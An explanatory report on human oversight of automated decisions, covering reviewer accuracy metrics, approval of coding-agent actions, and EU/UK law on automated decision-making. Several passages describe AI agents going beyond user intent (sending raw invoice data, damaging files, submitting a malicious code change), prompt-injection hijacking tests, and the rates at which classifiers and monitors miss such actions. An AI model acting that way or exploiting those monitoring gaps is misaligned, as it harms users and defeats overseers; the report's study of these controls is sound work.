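The workshops show what might keep people motivated, but Faas and colleagues did not test what helps people find errors. Motivating people and helping them find errors can conflict. Some participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, and some wanted an AI with a human or animal appearance, which the researchers warn could encourage over-reliance.

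### What to measure

An agency learns very little if it records only how often caseworkers override the software. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 applications, 900 of which the software has scored correctly. The agency also plants 20 errors in each caseworker's files and counts them separately.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
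| Correct outputs overturned | 10 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Right decisions after review | 930 | 870 |
| Average minutes per case | 6 | 2 |
| Planted errors caught | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Both override 5% of scores, but A's changes improve on the software's results and B's make them worse. Anyone who re-examines a sample of the caseworkers' files to get these counts should preferably not see what the caseworkers decided.

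An organisation can measure minutes per case to detect when reviewers no longer have time to check anything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. But time alone is a poor measure of quality. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged every severe case. With its help the cardiologists read faster and more consistently, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve, and they kept making most of the same kinds of error even when the AI had indicated the right diagnosis.

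The amount of review also depends on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but 29.6% of the other's. If an agency received 10,000 applications a day and each review took six minutes, a gap of that size would add 96 hours of work a day.

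Reviewers' confidence cannot replace these measures. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often felt very confident after missing a defect, while those in the heart-sound trial lost confidence in their initial answers, even though those answers were as good as before.

Planted errors give the agency a known right answer without a second assessment, but a small number of them gives an unreliable estimate of how many errors a caseworker catches. If caseworker A catches 8 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. The agency would need several months of results before judging an individual caseworker. It should also count each kind of error separately, since a caseworker who finds every planted wage error may still miss every misread foreign payslip.

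## Human approval of actions by AI agents

A caseworker who reviews a score makes one decision, but a person who supervises an AI agent may face dozens in a single task, because the agent asks permission to run each command. Most requests are harmless. Some are harmful only because of earlier steps, which the person approved without much thought or never saw. The agent often writes the explanation attached to a request, so the person relies on the agent's own account to check its work.

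Most of the evidence concerns coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read and edit a developer's files, run commands and use the internet.

### One task from instruction to log

Suppose a developer at the benefits agency asks a coding agent to stop the online form from accepting a monthly wage in the weekly wage box, and to correct the applications that already contain this error.

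The agent reads the code and proposes a plan, which the developer can reject or narrow. It then edits the form's code inside a project folder, often without asking, because the developer can restore the earlier version. To correct the applications, it must run a script on the agency's live database, which is outside the folder. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex works freely within a boundary and must request approval to cross it. The agent therefore shows the developer the command in a prompt and waits if the developer is away.

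The developer approves, and the script changes 4,000 records, including some with wages that were already correct. If the developer notices the error after 500 records, they can stop the script, but some of those records will already be wrong. The log shows which records changed, so the agency can restore them from a backup. If the script also emailed applicants about their new payments, the agency can't recall those emails.

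| Stage | What the developer can do | Prevent or undo? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and plan | Narrow the task or reject the plan | Prevent |
| Edits in the project folder | Restore the earlier version | Undo, easily |
| Permission prompt | Refuse the command | Prevent |
| Command running | Interrupt it | Prevent the rest, undo what has happened |
| Log | Find the changed records and restore them | Undo, if a backup exists |
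| Review of the finished code | Reject it before applicants use the form | Prevent harm from the code, but not from the command |

A coding agent's commands can do damage that a review of its code would not reveal. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample does not represent the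 profession.

### When each step looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user could read the approval prompt carefully and still miss the problem. The user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file and remember the original restriction.

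The researchers had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
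| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from the log to the combined statement, may have made no difference, because the plausible range for its effect ran from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Unsafe requests were far more common in the study than in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, so they would probably approve a larger share of unsafe requests in ordinary work.

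A separate program recorded each action and tracked which files the agent had made from which others, so the combined statement did not rely on the agent's description of its work. This protects the reviewer from a misleading summary, but in a separate test the program detected only 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the complete plans that Claude Code presented.

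A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A developer may also reject a safe plan because it is clumsy, so the rejected plans don't prove that people review plans better than commands. But plans do give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that the most common prompt in commercial products, a raw command on a single line, is among the least informative.

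Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since most testers approved the command even when they were fresh. The testers may also have been less careful than developers are with their own projects, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk.

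Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

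Experienced users also tend to move from approving actions to watching them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. However, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions can improve the agent's work, but this is different from catching a dangerous command, and an interruption may come after the damage is done.

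People sometimes catch harmful actions by AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a human reviewer rejected a malicious code change that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project.

### Rules, sandboxes and automated reviewers

Companies have responded by asking people to approve fewer actions. The simplest way is to set permissions by type of action. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and search text without a check, since neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them.

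The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. They also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

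Usually the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily authorised a deletion. A partial remedy is to spell out what the user has authorised, as the title of *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that users manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

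OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits the files and network connections an agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, which would once have interrupted a person. It approved 713 and refused seven. The coding agent then found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

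The second agent refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security and does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

A third approach is to ask a person to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances, such as whether a deleted file has a backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, therefore suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. Reversibility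 is also the wrong test for reading confidential data, because the file stays intact even if its contents leak.

Amazon relies more on tracing actions afterwards. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company gives each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and logs what it did and on whose behalf. Tracing makes harm easier to undo, but only the narrow permissions prevent any. Hembree also points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints, since they slow down the agents its customers pay to run. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same interest.

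### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current agents make people worse at overseeing them.

The argument begins with the user's two roles. The developer at the benefits agency wants the form fixed but is also supposed to check the agent's work sceptically. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and its interface presents them in the order that suits the software. People cope by approving out of habit and taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says. As the agent takes over more of the work, they also lose the skill and attention needed to notice mistakes.

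The paper then describes a feedback loop. Developers often judge and retrain AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. Tired users are more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If a company treats those approvals as signs of success, training will favour such plans, and people will examine them even less.

In Anthropic's tester study, refusals fell as prompts accumulated, which supports the claim about habit. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer flattering AI systems but do not show that any coding agent has changed in this way.

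They want developers of agents to slow users down at important decisions. An agent might ask users to record their own view before seeing its recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval rests on. It should group related actions so that users can judge them together, and leave anything that needs no human judgement to automated checks. Organisations that use agents should schedule breaks and rotations, have staff practise without AI, and plant known errors. They should also stop rewarding sheer output, and should not let people approve actions that benefit them. At the benefits agency, a colleague would therefore approve the database script.

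Some of these proposals have weak support. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who made their own judgement first were no better at catching the AI's errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the friction and that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance. They recommend combining several measures because they doubt any single one is enough.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection they consider is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that a clearer log does not help a reviewer who is too tired to read it or lacks the expertise to understand it.

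### Do fewer prompts protect people better?

One reply to the paper is that people should approve only a few important actions and let software screen the rest. Mitchell and colleagues would also limit what needs approval and add automated checks, but they disagree with this reply about the effect on the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who reads five requests a day carefully with one who gets 500 and clicks through them. On Mitchell and colleagues' account, even the reviewer with five requests may have lost track of what the agent is doing.

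The evidence for automated screening is fairly strong. In the tester study, Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm.

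Anthropic also commissioned a test in which outside testers tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. The models themselves provided nearly all of the protection, so the test is weaker evidence for auto mode than the first result alone would suggest.

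The evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful is much weaker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

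One group was asked to approve or reject every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Although the model selected actions almost perfectly, the second group approved 46% of these seven, compared with 40% in the first group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that fewer prompts led to better decisions.

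A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually.

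Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's study could not show the main advantage of selective approval. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the third group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, perhaps because they welcomed the offer. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the third group, so assignment was not fully random.

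The two studies are compatible because Yan's model passed every excessive action to a person, who often approved it, while Anthropic's classifier refused dangerous commands by itself. The classifier's advantage came from taking those decisions away from people, and the testers' 17% refusal rate early in a session suggests that shorter sessions alone would not have eliminated this advantage.

A person can still help by judging what the user meant, which is what the classifier does worst. The developer at the benefits agency, for example, knows whether "correct the applications" included emailing the applicants. An agency could let software block clearly dangerous commands and ask the developer only about irreversible ones, with a prompt that shows the original instruction and the combined effect of the steps so far. Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement in sessions lasting minutes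 or hours, but they have not tested whether a developer who gets four prompts a day still reads them after six months.

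## What the law counts as human involvement

Legislators have used two techniques to keep people involved in decisions that software makes or shapes. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people rights when a machine has decided something important about them with no meaningful human involvement, so its effect depends on what counts as meaningful. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to build systems that people can oversee, and requires the organisations that use them to assign capable people to oversee them. Neither technique sets a standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

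### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of 1978 had already barred courts from relying only on automated processing when a ruling involved an assessment of someone's behaviour.

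Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so a benefits agency whose software refuses claims by itself falls under Article 22. Opening an investigation is a less clear case, though stopping someone's payments in the meantime would probably be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The agency could make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorised them, or if the applicant explicitly consented. A public agency would normally need such a law, which must include measures to protect applicants. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health records used in decisions about disability benefits.

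Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if any human involvement counted, an agency could avoid the rule by having staff approve every output without checking it. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines from 2017, which require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". A 2025 draft from the Dutch authority goes further, requiring that reviewers have real power to overrule the software and use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The UK regulator had already advised that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for an override, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts. The Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged or forbade changes would have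 had trouble meeting that standard.

In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed the fine that PPC Land describes, ordering Uber to pay 824,990,000 euros. It found that between 2018 and 2022, software had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, cutting off their income from the app. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. According to a news report on Euronext, it maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

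### The SCHUFA judgment

The Uber case is about whether any person was involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a subtler problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), where one company produced a score and another acted on it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who could not get a loan because of her SCHUFA record asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

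The CJEU disagreed. Lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, and a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. The Court therefore held that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it calculated the score, even if bank staff handled the application afterwards. Otherwise the credit agency would have had no duty to tell the woman how the score worked, and the lender could not have told her because it did not know. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes.

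The same reasoning could apply to a company that calculates risk scores for a benefits agency. If caseworkers refuse nearly every applicant with a high score, the score may count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs each refusal letter.

The judgment sets no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. A high rate of agreement with the scores is also ambiguous evidence of reliance on them, since the scores may be accurate. An agency whose caseworkers rarely disagree with the software would need records of what they examined and why they agreed to show that they made the decisions themselves.

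### The pending reform

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, but the EU has not yet adopted the change. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. It would also establish that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a lender whose staff could assess applications has difficulty arguing that automation is necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

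The member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. The Council announced its final position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention automated decisions. This is consistent with EDRi's account but does not prove that the final position leaves Article 22 unchanged. The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations between the institutions could start.

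### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Most organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the UK regulator calls the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards".

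Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22C then requires safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations about it, obtain human intervention, and contest it.

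Restrictions remain for sensitive data. An agency that wanted software to decide disability claims from health records would need either the applicant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement. These regulations could raise or lower the standard.

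The intelligence services have a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If a supervisor could have intervened in a thousand decisions but never looked at one, all of them would still fall outside the rule. For other organisations, an unused opportunity to intervene does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted the general test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

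- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand how the system works, what its outputs mean and where it may fail;
- consider the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in it. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its later decisions. The ICO gives the example of a manager who reviews the records from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. That decision has meaningful human involvement, even though software flagged the employee.

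The criteria produce different results for the five ways of sending cases to a reviewer:

| Arrangement | Would it count as meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| A person approves every case | Yes, if they meet the criteria each time |
| The software refers doubtful cases | Only in the cases it refers |
| Staff check a random sample | Not in the unchecked cases, or in those checked after the decision took effect |
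| A supervisor monitors live | Not unless the supervisor assesses each decision before it takes effect |
| A person reviews complaints | No, but the law requires this kind of review as a safeguard |

Random sampling therefore has little legal value as human involvement, however useful it is for judging the software.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The consultation ended in May 2026, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's work in September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

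### Ten seconds or six minutes

Suppose two caseworkers at a UK benefits agency handle claims that software has scored and marked for refusal. The first approves every score, taking about ten seconds on each. The second spends six minutes on each file, compares the declared income with the payslips, and can reject the score.

The first caseworker acts before the refusal letter goes out and may formally have full authority to stop it. But nobody can read a set of payslips in ten seconds, so the caseworker is not considering the evidence. The unbroken run of approvals also suggests that the caseworker has no influence on the outcome. Under the draft guidance, these decisions are solely automated, and the agency must give every applicant the four safeguards. In the EU, the agency would be breaking the law unless one of the exceptions applied.

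The second caseworker's decisions have meaningful human involvement, provided the agency has explained what the software does and where it tends to fail. The test concerns how the caseworker takes part in the decision, so the decisions would still qualify if the caseworker agreed with nearly every score, or even made the agency's decisions less accurate by overturning more correct scores than wrong ones.

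Many real caseworkers fall between the two. One might have two minutes per file and authority to override the software, but need a supervisor's signature for each override. The draft guidance sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to judge from the circumstances whether this counts as human involvement.

An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need four caseworkers if they spent ten seconds on each decision, but 125 if they spent six minutes. It therefore has a financial reason to employ caseworkers who spend ten seconds on each decision and describe their work as the longer kind of review.

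The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many employers using such tools were probably making solely automated decisions and did not realise it.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has put a similar test into binding rules. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

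A loan officer who approved every score in ten seconds would fail the second requirement. A competent officer who examined the whole file would meet all three, even if the score strongly influenced the decision. The California rule is therefore narrower than Article 22 after SCHUFA, because in Europe the score itself can count as the decision if others draw strongly on it. An earlier California draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator removed this provision.

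The duties apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. Businesses will have to tell people before using the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so a public benefits agency would not have to follow them.

### The right to contest a decision

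In an appeal, a person reviews an automated decision after it has taken effect, often with evidence from the applicant that the software never had. But applicants can contest a decision effectively only if they know how the organisation reached it. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put the matter before a court or the competent authority instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, Rijo reports, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a compliant explanation.

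People also have to know that the right exists. In a Dutch survey that PPC Land cites, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

Under both the EU and UK rules, these rights depend on whether the decision was solely automated. An applicant whose file went to the ten-second caseworker can contest the decision under data protection law, while one whose file went to the six-minute caseworker has to rely on whatever appeal benefits law provides. This is reasonable if the second applicant received a careful decision, but if the review was only just good enough to count, that applicant may have lost a legal right and gained very little protection. An agency could avoid this problem by offering everyone the same appeal.

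### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk AI systems, whether or not a decision is solely automated. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that builds or supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

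The system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For benefits software, a caseworker or supervisor should be able to:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions, for example by misreading foreign payslips;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely, or rely too much, on a system's output;
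- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of an error;
- decide not to use the software in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

The Act does not guarantee that anyone will use these abilities well. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard. The clinicians in Beijing were warned not to rely completely on the AI, but its mistakes still misled some of them.

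Article 14 does not require a human in the loop for every high-risk system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a human on the loop may be enough. If the agency's caseworkers approved every score in ten seconds, the GDPR would treat the resulting decisions as solely automated, even if the software met all of Article 14's requirements.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches the faces of passers-by to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Since police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, the exception could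 remove much of the protection.

### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, in this case the benefits agency. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

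The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs help an investigator reconstruct a disputed decision, but six months may be too short to reveal unequal treatment of a small group of applicants. The agency must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. As a public body, it will usually have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

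Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so it is unclear whether the agency would breach it if the caseworker had only ten seconds per file. A regulator could argue that such a caseworker lacks the necessary support, but nobody has tested this argument because the duties do not apply yet.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as benefits software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its June vote, presents the amendments as support for companies that have to comply.

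Once the rules apply, the AI Act will also narrow the gap in people's rights under data protection law. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they will generally be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the six-minute caseworker's decisions, but it entitles the applicant only to an explanation, so the agency would not have to reconsider the case.

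### Who answers for automation bias

Article 14 brings automation bias, a concept from psychology, into law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the deployer has no equally explicit duty to reduce it.

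The deployer often has more control than the provider over the causes of automation bias. A company that supplies benefits software can decide how prominently to display a score and can add a warning next to it. But the agency using the software decides how many caseworkers to employ, whether their targets reward speed, and whether an override needs a supervisor's signature. The provider could therefore do everything Article 14 requires while the agency gives its caseworkers ten seconds per file. A regulator might still use the deployer's general duty to provide training and support, but that duty does not mention automation bias.

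Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the requirement will be hard to enforce, because automation bias is difficult to prove. If a caseworker accepts a wrong score and an honest applicant loses a benefit, proving automation bias would require showing that the caseworker gave the score more weight than the evidence warranted. The caseworker may instead have misread a payslip or made a reasonable judgement about a confusing file. Even the researchers in Beijing, who had every clinician's unaided reading of the same scans, could not attribute each harmful change of diagnosis to the AI.

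Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards companies use to show compliance should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for this bias. Standards could then require evidence from many decisions, which is easier to obtain than proof that bias affected a single one. For example, if caseworkers caught 60% of planted errors when they judged files without the AI's score but only 30% when they saw it first, a regulator could require the agency to change its procedure without establishing what any caseworker was thinking.

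## Responsibility, disputed values and the case for wider oversight

Suppose a caseworker with ten seconds per file approves a refusal that costs an honest applicant a month's rent. The letter has the caseworker's name on it, but the file doesn't name the people who bought the software, decided what counts as a high score and set the pace of work. The caseworker may therefore take the blame for other people's choices.

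People with different values disagree about which applicants should bear more of the software's errors. Giving the caseworker more time would not resolve this, because a caseworker has no authority to settle it for everyone. Researchers have argued that both the lack of time and the disagreement over values are reasons for oversight to involve more than a single reviewer.

### The moral crumple zone

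A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, studied how the press and accident reports assign blame, mostly in the United States, and did not examine legal liability.

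One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. At very steep angles the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

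The way regulators certify autopilots made the pilots likely to take the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The same could happen at the benefits agency. If the software complies with the AI Act partly because caseworkers can override it, every wrong refusal can be blamed on a caseworker who didn't override it.

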